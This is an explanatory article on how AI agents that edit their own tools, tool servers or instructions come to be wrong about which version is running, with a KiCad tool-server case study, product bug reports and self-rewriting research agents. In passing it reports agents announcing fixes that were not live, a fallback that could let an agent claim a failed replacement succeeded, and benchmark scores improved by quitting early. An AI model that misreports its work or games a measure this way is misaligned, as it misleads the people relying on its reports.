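# Stale self-models in agents that edit their own scaffolding or tools

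## How an agent comes to be wrong about its own tools

An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that lets it run programs, edit files, search, and send requests to other computers. Much of that software is stored in files, as are the instructions and notes that guide the model, so an agent that can edit files can often edit these too. Afterwards it can be wrong about which version is in use. It may report that a tool works while the faulty code is still running, or keep working around a fault that no longer exists. An agent's *self-model* is the set of assumptions about its own tools, instructions, memory and permissions that its words and actions reflect. The self-model is *stale* when, after a change, it no longer matches what is running.

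Agents now do a good deal of this editing. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes how the software around a model improves through edits that must first pass validation. With GLM-5, such edits raised the score from 46.1% to 57.0%. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), which covers agents for defensive software security, a plan can create, rewrite or delete a tool or an agent, including the agent's instructions and step budget. It can also add or delete a memory note that every agent sees. The system rejects a plan whose edits do not apply. In general, however, an edit that applies cleanly changes only the stored version, and the agent's next action may still run on the old copy.

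### The parts of an agent

A language model keeps nothing between requests. Anthropic explains in its guide to prompt caching that its coding agent, Claude Code, therefore re-sends the full *context* each time: the standing instructions, the project notes, every earlier message and every tool result. The model's information about its own tools comes from this context or from training, and a statement in the context stays there even if it is no longer true.

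The *scaffold*, which many writers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a control loop. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the infrastructure that the system provides from code that the agent writes as it works, such as temporary tools and reusable skills. This distinction is less clear for an agent that edits itself, because a script it wrote for one task may later become one of the tools in its scaffold.

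*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the control loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the context to the model, which either answers the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the scaffold carries it out, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. Each round is a step, and the model's choice in that round is a decision. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so an agent acting on a wrong belief can do a lot of damage before a person looks.

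A *process* is a running program. When a computer launches a program, it loads a copy of the instructions from the file and runs that copy. Editing the file afterwards generally doesn't change the process, so two processes launched from the same file can behave differently if the file was edited between launches.

A *tool server* is a separate process that offers tools to an agent, often over a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The scaffold fetches a list of the server's tools, with each tool's name, description and expected arguments, shows the list to the model, and passes the model's calls to the server. Starting a new conversation does not necessarily restart the server, and the MCP specification advises against tying the life of a local server process to a single conversation.

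*Memory*, finally, means notes that the scaffold keeps outside the context and puts back into it later.

### Stored, running and believed versions

Each component has three versions. The *stored version* is the one saved on disk or in a repository. The *running version* is the one that will handle the agent's next action. The *believed version* is the one the agent acts as if it were using. "Belief" here means a pattern in what the agent writes and does, with no claim about an inner life. *Activation* is the event that makes the stored version the running version, such as a restart, a reload or a new session.

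An agent that edits its own tools can make two mistakes about which version is running. In an *early error*, it believes an edit is live while the old version is still running. In a *late error*, it relies on how the old version behaved after the new version has gone live.

The stored and running versions of software often differ, with or without agents. Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs across many machines, creates each running unit from a template, and changing the template does not directly affect existing units. Agents add a further risk because they can easily inspect the wrong copy. An agent that opens its edited file to confirm a repair sees only the stored version. This is probably the most natural route into an early error, because the agent has checked its repair and the check seemed to confirm it.

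Changes to different parts of a single tool can also take effect at different times. The code runs in the tool server, while the description that the model reads is in the context, so the tool can run new code while the model still reads the old description.

### When an edit takes effect

How long the stored and running versions stay apart depends on the kind of component.

| Component | When an edit takes effect | What can stay old until then |
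|---|---|---|
| Script launched afresh on each call | At the next call | Only the results of earlier calls, which remain in the context |
| Module already imported by a running process | When the process restarts or explicitly reloads the module | The code that the process executes |
| Tool list fetched at connection | When the client fetches the list again and shows it to the model | The names, descriptions and arguments in the model's view |
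| Instruction file read at session start | At the next session, or when the scaffold reloads the file | The instructions in the context |
| Memory entry fetched on demand | At the next fetch | Any copy that an earlier fetch put into the context |
| Container image | When someone builds a new image and recreates the container from it | Everything inside the running container |

The same file can fall under either of the first two rows. According to the Python documentation's *Modules*, Python executes a file when a user launches it as a script, but imports a module (a file of code that other programs use) only once per session, so a changed module needs a restart or a reload. Codex's shell tool launches new processes, as Bolin notes, so a script the agent runs through it is always current. An agent that has seen its edits take effect immediately through the shell has some reason to expect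 the same of a long-running tool server, but the server keeps running the old code until it restarts or reloads the module.

"Fetched at connection" fits older versions of MCP better than the current one. The release of 28 July 2026, which Model Context Protocol (2026) announced, abolished the opening handshake and the session. Under Model Context Protocol (2026)'s list of changes, tool lists no longer vary by connection, and each list must carry a time for which a client may treat it as fresh. The rule in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) is that a list counts as fresh while

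now < time received + time to live.

The time a server declares for reusing its tool list is only a hint, since the server may change its tools before the time is up. The server can also notify clients that have opted in of a change, which makes their saved lists stale at once. In the Python client, as described in Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, a server by default declares its list stale immediately and the client saves nothing. If the server declares a longer time, the client can reuse the list for up to 24 hours, and a request that overlaps with a change notice may still get the old list once more.

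Even a freshly fetched tool list may not reach the model. Anthropic writes that, on supported models, Claude Code by default keeps the tool list from the first request until the conversation ends, and supplies tools on demand from servers that connect later. Engineers chose some of the delay between an edit and its activation deliberately, to save money. A provider can reuse earlier computation only when the start of the new context exactly matches the old one. The tool list is near the start, so changing it means paying to process the whole conversation again. Bolin therefore warns that acting on a change notice in the middle of a long conversation can be expensive.

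Claude Code reads the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, at the start of a session and keeps that copy until a restart, or until a command clears the conversation or replaces it with a summary. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* adds that opening the file through the memory command also picks up a change. Instruction files in subfolders behave like the memory entry in the table. Claude Code loads one when the agent first works in that folder, so an edit before then takes effect, but a later edit leaves the old text in the conversation. A component's name does not reliably show when an edit to it will take effect. The notes that Claude writes for itself are called memory, but Anthropic's guide to these files explains that they load at the start of every conversation, so they belong in the table's row for instruction files.

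A container image is a ready-to-run package containing a program and the libraries and default settings it needs, and a container is a running instance of an image. Kubernetes' *Containers* instructs users not to change the code of a running container, but to build a new image and then recreate the container. An agent may edit the source and forget to build the image, or build the image and forget that the old container is still serving its requests.

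Some components apply edits without a restart, which is known as *hot reload*. According to Anthropic's troubleshooting guide, Claude Code applies a change to its main settings file within seconds, but a change to its list of MCP servers takes effect only after a restart. These rules can also change between versions. Before version 2.1.251, a change of output style in the middle of a session took effect only after the user cleared the conversation or began a new one; it now applies from the next message. An agent could therefore accurately recall a rule from its training and still be wrong about the version it is running in.

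### An edit at step 10, a restart at step 30

Suppose an agent has a search tool that runs inside a tool server and wrongly returns only the first 20 matches. At step 10 the agent edits the tool's file to remove the limit. Nobody restarts the server until step 30, when a user does so for an unrelated reason, just before the agent's decision at that step. The session ends at step 50.

| Steps | Stored version | Running version | If the agent believes the old version runs | If the agent believes the new version runs |
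|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Old | Old | Correct | Does not arise, as no new version exists |
| 11–29 | New | Old | Correct | Early error |
| 30–50 | New | New | Late error | Correct |

At step 12 the agent searches for every place where a program uses a certain function. It gets 20 results, assumes they are the complete set, renames the function in those 20 places and leaves the others broken. Nothing alerts the agent to this error at that point. If it happens to know that there are more than 20 uses, it may instead notice that the limit still applies, conclude that its fix to the limit was faulty, and rewrite code that was correct.

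At step 17 the agent correctly works out that the server is still running the old code, and it sensibly begins searching folder by folder to stay under the limit. At step 30 this belief becomes a late error, although the agent has done nothing new. The agent keeps searching folder by folder until step 38, when one folder returns 31 matches and the agent drops the workaround.

The search with 31 matches was a *probe*, a call whose result differs between the two versions and so shows which is running. A search with five matches gives the same result under both, so an agent can make many such searches without getting any evidence of which version it has. In this example the early error causes mistakes in the work and the late error only slows it down, but with other tools it could easily be the reverse.

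### The misjudgement rate

The *misjudgement rate* is the share of decisions after an edit at which the believed version and the running version differ. If N is the number of decisions after the edit, E the number of early errors among them and L the number of late errors, then

misjudgement rate = (E + L) / N.

In the example, N is 40, the number of decisions from step 11 to step 50. The agent was in early error from step 11 to step 16 (six decisions) and in late error from step 30 to step 37 (eight decisions), so the rate is 14/40, or 35%. The same formula holds after several edits in a row. An early error then means that the agent believes a newer version is running than the one that is, and a late error means that it believes an older one is.

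Other denominators give very different figures for the same events. The agent misjudged the version after its only edit, so its error rate per edit is 100%. If it had also worked through nine other sessions without editing anything, its rate per session would be 10%. The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each make ten edits and a total of 400 decisions after them. Agent A is wrong for exactly one decision after every edit, while agent B is wrong after only one edit but stays wrong for 100 decisions. A's error rate is 100% per edit and 2.5% per decision, while B's is 10% per edit and 25% per decision. Decisions seem the best default because harm can build up for as long as the wrong belief lasts, but a team that wants to know how often to expect trouble after an edit would reasonably count edits.

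*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes which command does what while an agent works, then counts calls to commands that are no longer valid. Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 such calls per task (165 in total) and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. These counts are hard to interpret without the total number of calls per task. When the benchmark combined this change with other difficulties, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer outdated calls because they gave up early, so an agent can score better on this measure by quitting.

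The rate also depends on factors outside the agent, such as when the restart happens. If the restart had come at step 12, only the decision at step 11 could have been an early error. Two agents' rates are therefore comparable only in trials where both agents have the same delay before activation.

### Whose edit, and what evidence of belief

How much a reported case reveals about stale self-models depends on whether the agent made the edit itself and whether anyone observed its belief.

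An agent that edits a tool has a record of the edit in its context, at least until the scaffold trims the conversation. That record gives it reason to expect the new version, which makes early errors more likely. When somebody else changes the tool without telling the agent, all its experience is of the old version, which makes late errors more likely. In one test in *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a calendar service renamed a field without notice, and an agent with earlier experience kept writing the old name even though the tool definition it could see listed the new one. Other studies change a fact in the agent's surroundings rather than its tools. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), the agent answers using a shop setting of 100 after it has dropped to 50. These experiments show that outdated information in the context can determine what an agent does, but they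 are weaker evidence about an agent that has just rewritten the tool itself and has good reason to remember the change.

The best evidence of what an agent believes about its tools is a statement from the agent. If it writes that its search now returns all matches while a log shows the old code running, the belief is clearly wrong. More often an observer must infer the belief from the agent's actions, and the inference can be mistaken. An agent may repeat an old call because it is imitating its earlier calls, without any belief about which version is running. Old behaviour can also come from a different component. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent a new self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let it gather memories under that description, and then restored the original text while keeping the memories. The agent's score for decisiveness was 2.0 originally,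 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained. The test was small, with five tasks and one model family, but anyone judging by behaviour alone might have wrongly concluded that the edited description was still loaded.

Some reports describe how an agent could be wrong about its tools but contain no evidence of what it believed. A user's feature request on the forum of the code editor Cursor, under the heading *MCP*, describes how Cursor's command-line agent ignores a server's notice of changed tools and keeps the old list until the session restarts. The agent could therefore be wrong about which tools are available, but the request does not establish whether any agent acted on such a mistaken belief.

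## Two agents and a circuit-design server that kept running old code

In March 2026, two AI agents exchanged numbered messages about a tool server for KiCad, a free program for designing electronic circuits. The *developer agent* maintained the server's Python code, and the *using agent* was using the server to draw a circuit. The messages are files in the server's public code repository, which Supported Systems (2026) hosts. They are unusually good evidence because they contain both an agent's statements about which version of a tool was running and the tool's results. However, the using agent did not edit the code itself and knew of the change only from a message.

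### A fix with no visible effect

The problem involved the TL072, a chip with two amplifiers that is labeled U2 in the drawing. KiCad draws it as three units, one for each amplifier and a third for the power pins. The using agent gives the server a batch file listing what to draw. The file can place a symbol at fixed coordinates or at a particular pin, whose position the server looks up. In Supported Systems' *Message 005* (2026), the using agent reported that the lookup measured every pin from unit 1. A +5V power symbol for pin 8, which belongs to unit 3, therefore landed near unit 1. The agent worked around the problem by giving coordinates instead.

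The developer agent replied in Supported Systems' *Message 006* (2026) under the heading "Fix shipped". The old lookup had found only the first unit of U2. The new code, in sexp_parser.py, works out which unit owns the pin and measures from there. All 293 of the server's tests passed, including seven new ones, but the developer agent did not mention a restart. A test run normally starts its own process and loads the code from disk, so these results were evidence about the stored code but not about the server process that the using agent was connected to.

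The using agent reconnected to the server twice, changed its batch file to refer to pins again, and drew a new schematic. According to Supported Systems' *Message 007* (2026), the client confirmed that it had reconnected, and the drawing tool, apply_batch, reported success. It had placed the right number of power symbols, 22, made up of the 20 from before and two new ones. But both new symbols were in the wrong place, with unit 1 at (322, 130) and unit 3 at (345, 225), in millimetres.

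| New power symbol | Expected position | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| +5V, for pin 8 | About (342.9, 217.2) | (320.04, 116.84) |
| GND, for pin 4 | About (342.9, 232.4) | (320.04, 142.24) |

The +5V symbol was about 10 centimetres from where it belonged. KiCad's electrical check, which looks for faults such as unconnected pins, found nine errors. Pins 4 to 8 had no connection, and some of the flags meant to mark unit 2's pins as deliberately unused were on two capacitors instead.

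### Why the success report was misleading

The two reassuring reports, that the client had reconnected and that apply_batch had placed 22 symbols, were both true. But the old code would have produced them too, so neither was evidence that the fix was live. An agent that read no further would probably have made an early error, and the two extra symbols would have made it more confident.

Counting symbols can reveal that some are missing, though not that some are in the wrong place. In Supported Systems' *label_connections regression* (2026), a later version of the server dropped all 46 labels that the batch file attached to pins. The tool gave no error message, but the agent using the server noticed that the number of labels had fallen from 48 to 2.

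The using agent probably didn't make an early error itself. It switched to pin references before it knew whether they worked, but it described the run as a test and kept its coordinates when the test failed. If it ever believed the fix was live, it had dropped that belief by the time it wrote message 007.

The developer agent is a better candidate. It wrote that pin references "now" resolve to the correct unit, which was true of the file on disk, and it gave no further steps. After an earlier fix, in Supported Systems' *Message 002* (2026), it had written "No MCP server restart required" and told the using agent to run its batch again. The remark about restarting may have applied only to adding symbol libraries, the subject of that fix. Still, the earlier fix did reach the using agent, so both agents had some reason to expect the next one to arrive the same way. We can only infer whether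 the developer agent believed that the new lookup was running in the other agent's server.

### What stayed in memory

The using agent guessed that reconnecting had renewed the connection without reloading the Python module. It could not compare version numbers because it had listed the server's version as unknown in Supported Systems' *Message 001* (2026). It asked the developer agent what would activate the fix and suggested that the server might need a restart.

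In Supported Systems' *Message 008* (2026), the developer agent agreed with the guess. Its explanation, with some detail filled in about how Python works, comes to this:

1. When the server started, Python read sexp_parser.py, built a module from it in memory, and entered that module in a table, sys.modules.
2. The developer agent changed the file on disk. The module in memory stayed as it was.
3. The reconnect replaced the channel that carries messages between the client and the server. The same server process was at the other end.
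4. When apply_batch next had to find a pin, it used the old module. Python looks in the table before it looks on disk, so even a new import statement would have returned the old copy.

The developer agent recommended restarting the server process. It also gave the using agent a good test to confirm the result, which was to place the +5V symbol by its pin and see whether it landed near unit 3 or unit 1.

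### A second reconnect, and the case against reloading

The using agent's next report, Supported Systems' *Label overlap on components + pin-ref fix still inactive* (2026), describes another test after another reconnect. The +5V symbol landed at (322.58, 137.16), again near unit 1, which was now at (325, 150), and the electrical check again found nine errors. The agent also cited the advice that only a full restart would help, so it seems to have understood this but not acted on it. If the developer agent's explanation was right, this test could not have succeeded.

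The agent may not have been able to follow the advice. Users normally type Claude Code's reconnect command themselves, so a person may have done the reconnecting, and the messages don't show who could restart the process. The mistake was the choice of test, which may not have been the agent's. The agent said plainly that the fix was not active and kept using coordinates.

It also asked whether the server could detect outdated modules and reload them when a client reconnects. The developer agent advised against this in Supported Systems' *Message 010* (2026). Python's importlib.reload runs a module's file again and updates the module in place, but it does not replace pieces of the old module that other parts of the program may already hold. The developer agent listed stale references, cached closures and broken type checks as hazards.

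The server's code could easily run into the first of these. In Supported Systems' *Add label auto-offset with per-connection stub_length and direction overrides* (2026), the change that accompanied message 010, the drawing code in batch.py imports a group of label settings by name from config.py. One of them is the length of the stub, the short wire that joins a label to its pin. If someone later edits that length and reloads only config.py, the reloaded module holds the new length, but batch.py still refers to the old settings and continues to draw stubs of the old length.

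A closure is a function that keeps access to variables from where it was created. A closure created and stored before the reload can keep using old values or calling old functions. Reloading a file that defines a class (a template for objects) also creates a second class with the same name. Python treats the two classes as different, so an object made before the reload can fail a type check against the new one.

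Careful programmers can sometimes reload modules safely, for example by also reloading everything that depends on them in the right order. If they miss something, the process runs a mixture of old and new code. This is arguably worse than running only old code, because testing one function may then give the wrong idea about another. A restart avoids the mixture. The developer agent's simplest suggestion was to restart the whole Claude Code session, which would restart the server but also interrupt the using agent's work.

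### When did the new code go live?

The eleventh message, Supported Systems' *7.62mm default stub causes net bridges* (2026), is the first to report newer code in use. The agent using the server wrote that it now recognised the new label options. The agent also cited a count of wire collisions, but this is weaker evidence because the label change had not added that count. The best evidence was a new fault, in which stubs joined three pairs of circuits that should have been separate. The update had tripled the default stub length, and the old default would probably not have caused this.

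The times in the message headers are unreliable, because message 007 has a time more than an hour later than the commit that contains it. According to the commit times at Supported Systems, the pin fix entered the repository at 16:46 on 8 March, and the report of newer code entered it 7 hours and 39 minutes later, at 00:25 the next day. The commits don't record when anyone restarted the server, so this gap doesn't show how long the old code ran.

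In the eleventh message, the using agent wrote that the new code was live after a reconnect, but did not mention a restart. Somebody may have restarted the server without either agent recording it. Or reconnecting may sometimes have started a new process, contrary to what the developer agent had written. In that case, the repaired lookup could already have been running in message 007 and failed on this circuit. Both agents would then have made the opposite mistake, blaming an old version that was no longer running.

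Later messages do not rule out this possibility. In Supported Systems' *Pre-scan fix confirmed, C7 pin 2 stub edge case* (2026), the using agent confirmed that another fix worked but described the problem with U2's pins as "unchanged", and it still relied on coordinates. In Supported Systems' *lib_symbol_mismatch explanation + zero errors celebration* (2026), the developer agent still listed the handling of U2's units as something to investigate.

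An old process still seems the more likely explanation for the failures in messages 007 and 009. The fix had passed a test in which pins 1, 5 and 8 resolved to units 1, 2 and 3, yet in the using agent's drawings the symbols landed near unit 1, as they had before the fix. The using agent first reported that pins resolved only to unit 1 and later that each pin resolved to all three units, which would fit a change of code in between. But the developer agent did not report inspecting the running process, and it based its explanation in message 008 on how Python normally behaves.

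In a later exchange in Supported Systems' *Bridges persist* (2026), another fix left the result of the electrical check unchanged, and this time the using agent blamed the logic of the new code. The developer agent accepted that diagnosis, and the errors disappeared after the next fix. The using agent could not have told from the unchanged result alone whether the new code had failed to load or had loaded but did not work.

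The probe from message 008 might have settled whether the pin fix ever worked. The eleventh message lists power labels at (342.90, 217.17) and (342.90, 232.41), almost exactly where the fix should have put them, but this is poor evidence because the agent was still placing U2's power labels by coordinates. The later status reports give no position for a +5V symbol placed by its pin. The workaround was sensible if the fix was faulty, but if the fix was live and working by then, the using agent was making a late error by keeping a workaround it no longer needed.

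The developer agent changed how it announced fixes. Its notice in Supported Systems' *Message 012* (2026) still didn't mention the restart, but from Supported Systems' *Message 014* (2026) onwards its notices regularly described what should happen "after server restart". The using agent then knew when to expect the new behaviour, although it still had to find out whether the server had restarted.

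A misjudgement rate can't be calculated from these messages because the agents chose what to report and left out most of the decisions they made in between. Even for the recorded tests, the running version is partly inferred, so an observer could not confidently mark each belief as right or wrong.

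## Coding assistants that keep old tools, plugins and settings after an edit

In the KiCad exchange, the old code probably survived in the tool server's process. The coding assistant connected to the server also keeps copies of tool lists, plugin files and connection settings, and it can go on using them after the originals change. Users and developers have documented this in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw, with a different mechanism in each. People seem to have made most of the edits in these reports, and none of the reports quotes an agent's account of which version it was using. The reports are good evidence that common products create the conditions for a stale self-model, but they don't show how often agents have one.

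### Cursor: new code behind an old tool list

In the Cursor forum thread *MCP Server doesn't update*, Mike1111 reported that changes to a local server's tools and descriptions did not appear in the editor. Neither clicking "Reload MCP Server" nor switching the server off and on helped. A reply explained that the button restarts the server, but that Cursor keeps showing the tool list it had loaded before.

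Here the new code runs but the agent still has the old tool list, which is almost the reverse of the KiCad case. If the edit added a tool, the agent can't see it and may conclude that the new tool's code is faulty. If the edit renamed an argument, the agent may send the old name to code that no longer accepts it. Edits that change only a tool's internal code work normally after the reload, so an agent could make several of these successfully and then be misled when it adds a tool or renames an argument.

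Cursor's staff have not always known what activates a change. In *Can't properly reload locally running MCP server*, they first advised a user to reload the editor window or to quit and reopen Cursor. The user found that only the second worked, and staff then confirmed that the old tool list survives a window reload. Users of four versions reported much the same thing:

| Cursor version | What left the list out of date | What refreshed it |
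|---|---|---|
| 3.8.11 | Switching the server off and on; reloading the window | Quitting and reopening Cursor |
| 3.9.16 | "Reload MCP Server"; switching the server off and on | Restarting Cursor |
| 3.12.17 | Reconnecting; a change notice from the server | Restarting Cursor |
| 3.17.8 | Reconnecting or reloading, when the server had removed tools | Quitting Cursor completely |

The last two rows come from Drake, in *MCP server regression*, and from later replies in that thread. Staff told Drake that Cursor saves the tool list on purpose, but that it wrongly fails to clear the saved list when it reconnects. The user of version 3.17.8 found that Cursor keeps one file per tool on disk. Reconnecting seemed to add and update these files but not to delete the files for tools the server had removed, so those tools often still appeared on the settings page and in the agent's catalog. An agent that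 deleted a tool could therefore still see it. By early November 2026, Cursor's staff had not announced a fix and still recommended a full restart.

### The notice that a tool list has changed

MCP has a message for this situation, called notifications/tools/list_changed. Under the July 2026 revision, which Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) describes, it works as follows:

1. The client opens a long-lived stream to the server and names the kinds of notice it wants, such as changes to the tool list.
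2. The server replies with the kinds it has agreed to send. It must not send any that the client did not request.
3. When its tools change, the server sends a notice.
4. The client requests the tool list again.

The fourth step is essential because the notice signals only that something has changed. If the connection to a local server drops and comes back, the client must also repeat the first step, since the server does not retain the client's earlier request.

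The running server sends the notice, so it is of limited use to an agent that edits files. According to Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, a server built with the official TypeScript library sends the notice automatically when its program registers, updates or disables a tool. Saving a new source file does none of these things, so the old process keeps running with the same tools and sends no notice. Even a restart would probably not have produced a notice about the KiCad pin fix, which changed how a tool worked but apparently not its entry in the list.

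The feature request *MCP*, about Cursor's command-line agent, demonstrates what happens when a client ignores a server's notice that its tool list has changed. The server starts with one tool, trigger_refresh. Calling it makes the server add a second tool, hello_world, and send the notice. Cursor never requested the list again, so hello_world was unavailable until the session restarted. An agent that had written hello_world itself would be unable to call it, even though the code was correct and the server offered the tool.

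A commenter on the request called this a fault in the client, but added that the specification seems only to imply that clients should fetch the list again. Cursor staff suggested the notice to Drake as a workaround, but Drake found that it had worked in most older releases tested and no longer worked in 3.12.17.

According to the same feature request, Claude Code also ignored the notice. Anthropic's current documentation describes Claude Code fetching the updated list when a notice arrives, so this appears to be fixed. But if the fetch fails, Claude Code keeps the old tools until a later fetch succeeds. With servers on the July 2026 revision, it also limits how often it reopens a notice stream that keeps closing. After five reopenings in an hour, it waits about six hours before the next. If the stream keeps closing within ten seconds, it stops trying for that connection after three attempts.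 In a long unattended session, the agent's tool list could be hours old even though no component had malfunctioned. A user can get the changes sooner by reconnecting the server manually.

### Claude Code: a cache that ignored edits

A plugin for Claude Code is a package of instructions, scripts and tool servers. Kusnierczyk, in *Claude Code Plugin Cache*, describes editing a file in a local plugin, restarting Claude Code and finding that the old version still ran. Claude Code had copied the plugin into a cache, under the plugin's name and version number. At each start, it used any cached copy with the same name and number without checking whether the original had changed.

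Restarting alone therefore could not activate the edit. The developer had to raise the version number or delete the cached copy before restarting. Kusnierczyk mentions no warning in the interface and describes the edits as silently failing to apply. An agent that had learned to restart after every edit would still have been wrong to believe the edit was active, and would have believed it more confidently than an agent that hadn't.

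Anthropic has fixed this for local development. According to its current guide to plugin marketplaces, which are catalogs of plugins, Claude Code reads a plugin directly from its folder if the user added the marketplace from a local directory and the catalog gives the plugin's location as a relative path. Edits then take effect at the next session, or when the user runs /reload-plugins, even if the version number stays the same. People who install from a hosted marketplace still get a cached copy. If the author has set a version number in the plugin's own description file, users generally stay on that version until the author changes the number. An agent that maintains such a plugin could publish a repair, forget to change the number, and wrongly believe that its users have it.

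When Claude Code updates a plugin automatically, it changes the copy on disk, but by design the current session keeps the version it has loaded. The interface then displays "Plugin updated" and the command that applies the update, according to Anthropic's installation guide. According to Anthropic's plugin reference, background monitors need a new session instead, and so do a plugin's tool servers if the session has no interactive terminal.

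According to the same reference, Claude Code leaves the folder for a plugin's old version on disk for about two weeks so that sessions already using it can continue. Claude's file-search tools skip that folder to avoid returning outdated code. If an agent in a session still running the old version searches for the plugin's code, it would therefore find only the new version, which could mislead it.

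Cursor has had a similar problem with plugins. In *Plugin marketplace sync is stale*, the "Update/Reinstall" option had no effect, and deleting the cache folders did not reliably help. The recommended workaround was to keep the plugin in a local folder that Cursor reads directly.

### Gemini CLI: a restart with the old settings

h30s (2026), in *fix(core): create new McpClient on restart to apply updated config*, repaired a fault in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. For each tool server, Gemini CLI creates a client object, a part of the running program that manages the connection. The object holds the server's settings, including the command that launches it, the command's arguments, environment variables and a time limit. When a user restarted or reloaded the server, Gemini CLI disconnected the object and then used the same one again. The object could not replace its stored settings,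 so it connected with the old ones.

If an agent wrote a better version of its server in a new file and changed the launch command to point to that file, this fault would make a restart launch the old file again. The agent would have followed the developer agent's advice in the KiCad exchange, but the new process would be running the old program. If the agent had edited the original file instead, the same restart would have loaded its changes, because a restart activates only what the program reads again when it starts.

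h30s does not record what the interface displayed, but describes the new settings as "silently ignored", which suggests that a user saw an ordinary restart. Quitting Gemini CLI itself would presumably have cleared the old object from memory. The repair discards the old object and always creates a new one from the current settings. The project accepted it on 24 February 2026, with a test for this case.

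### OpenClaw: code, process and settings out of step

OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own machines. MOSS, a system that replaces its own code while in service, runs on OpenClaw. OpenClaw's central process, the Gateway, connects the agent to chat services, plugins and model providers. *Gateway Restart Behavior* (Cai, 2026), written with the help of Cai's own OpenClaw agent, describes an upgrade run with the --no-restart option, which left the old Gateway running after the new code was on disk. The settings file did not properly match either version, because it contained plugin entries from an older layout and OpenClaw was now checking them against the new version.

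An agent in this state can't determine which version it is using from a single check. Checking the installed program's version number starts a fresh copy from disk, which could report the new version while the old Gateway handles the agent's next action. Cai doesn't describe what OpenClaw displayed at the time. The fix was to remove the outdated plugin entries, run the upgrade again and refresh the Gateway service so it started from the newly installed code.

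Cai also encountered a restart that came later than expected. Changing certain settings scheduled a restart, but OpenClaw delayed it for up to about 30 seconds to let current work finish. An agent that tested its change during the delay would have seen the old behaviour. If it then adopted a workaround and didn't notice the restart, it would have wrongly assumed that the old behaviour continued.

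The developers have since changed much of this. According to OpenClaw's *Config hot reload*, most settings now apply without restarting the Gateway, including the plugin and login settings that Cai lists as needing a restart. When a restart is needed, the Gateway restarts itself by default. While plugin changes are waiting, the control panel shows "unapplied config", and a program can detect this by comparing the saved settings with a fingerprint of the settings in use. Requests to create, change or delete an agent report success only after the running Gateway has applied the change, so these reports are much better evidence that a change has taken effect than the ones in the KiCad exchange.

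Mismatched code can still occur, and OpenClaw's *Updates and rollbacks* gives instructions for "split brain" installs, where a machine has both an old and a new copy of the program. As a safeguard, OpenClaw records which version last wrote the settings file, and an older copy will not start, stop or restart the Gateway service.

### A fallback that would have hidden the failure

An agent can also be wrong about its tools when the new tool works properly. *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing* (Saxton, 2026) describes a two-week trial of a new search tool for a group of agents that Adrian Saxton runs at home. Saxton planned to record a set of searches on the first day and repeat them on the fourteenth. Every agent's instructions named the new tool, and the agents were to use the old one only if necessary. Saxton called the new tool directly and it answered correctly.

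On the first day, Saxton ran one job as a scheduled task, the way the agents normally work, and the system denied the agent permission to use the new tool. Saxton had never added it to a list of permitted tools, though the old tool was already on one. The direct call had not revealed this because it bypassed the permission check. With one line added to the permissions, the same job returned results from the new tool.

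Without that test, every agent would have requested the new tool, been refused, and used the old one as instructed. After two weeks, Saxton would have compared the old tool with itself. The results would have looked normal, and only one line in each transcript would have recorded the substitution.

Saxton observed the refusal directly, but the agents had not edited anything, and what they believed is inferred from their instructions. Each run would have begun with a false assumption about which search tool was available, and the refusal would have given the agent good reason to drop it almost at once. Saxton had said more than once that every search now went through the new tool, and could have been wrong about this for the whole fortnight. The trial would then have been worthless even if the agents' misjudgement rate was very low.

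When an agent replaces one of its own tools, keeping the old one as a fallback is good practice, but it can hide a failed replacement. If the new tool never becomes available, the work continues with the old one, and the agent may report that the replacement succeeded.

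## Research agents that rewrite their own code: where the edit takes effect

People made most of the edits in the products above, but in four research systems from 2024 and 2025, the agent rewrites its own code or tools. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, which writes a new version of itself and then tests it on benchmark tasks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method but keeps a branching family of agents. In *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an agent can replace parts of itself while it runs. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prompts an agent to write its own tools during a task.

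Two of the names refer to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. The real systems test changes instead. In all four, the agent makes the edit itself, but we can only infer what it believed about the running version because the researchers didn't set out to measure this.

| System | What the agent edits | When the new code first runs | What happens if the edit fails |
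|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | The code for the next version of the agent | When the next version starts | The failed version stays in the archive, and the best version so far makes the next edit |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code for a child agent | When the child starts | The system discards a child that can't run or can't edit code |
| Gödel Agent | Functions in the memory of the running program | At the next call to the function, or in the next round | The agent starts a new round with the error message |
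| Live-SWE-agent | Scripts on disk | At the next command that runs the script | The agent sees the command's output and can revise the script |

### SICA: editing a successor

SICA alternates between testing and editing. It runs the current version on the benchmarks and records its accuracy, running time and cost. It then runs the version with the best results so far on the agent's own code, with instructions to study the earlier results, choose one improvement and implement it. The changed code becomes the next version.

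Robeyns and colleagues published a log of one such edit, which took about ten minutes. The main agent delegates work to sub-agents, which it calls much as it would call a tool. One reviewed the archive and recommended a feature. Another wrote the feature, a component called DiffSummarizer, and got its tests to pass. To check the work, a third ran a command that failed after 120 seconds, then switched to a short test script and reported success. The failed command was probably an attempt to start the new version of the agent. If so, the main agent submitted the edit after a test of one component, and the complete new version may not have run properly until the benchmarks.

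The editing agent runs the old code throughout. Its context begins with documentation for its current tools, followed later by the files it has open, which may include the edited source of those same tools. Even these files can look out of date because SICA, to save money, leaves the original text of an open file in place and appends each edit as a list of changed lines. It merges the two only after several edits have accumulated.

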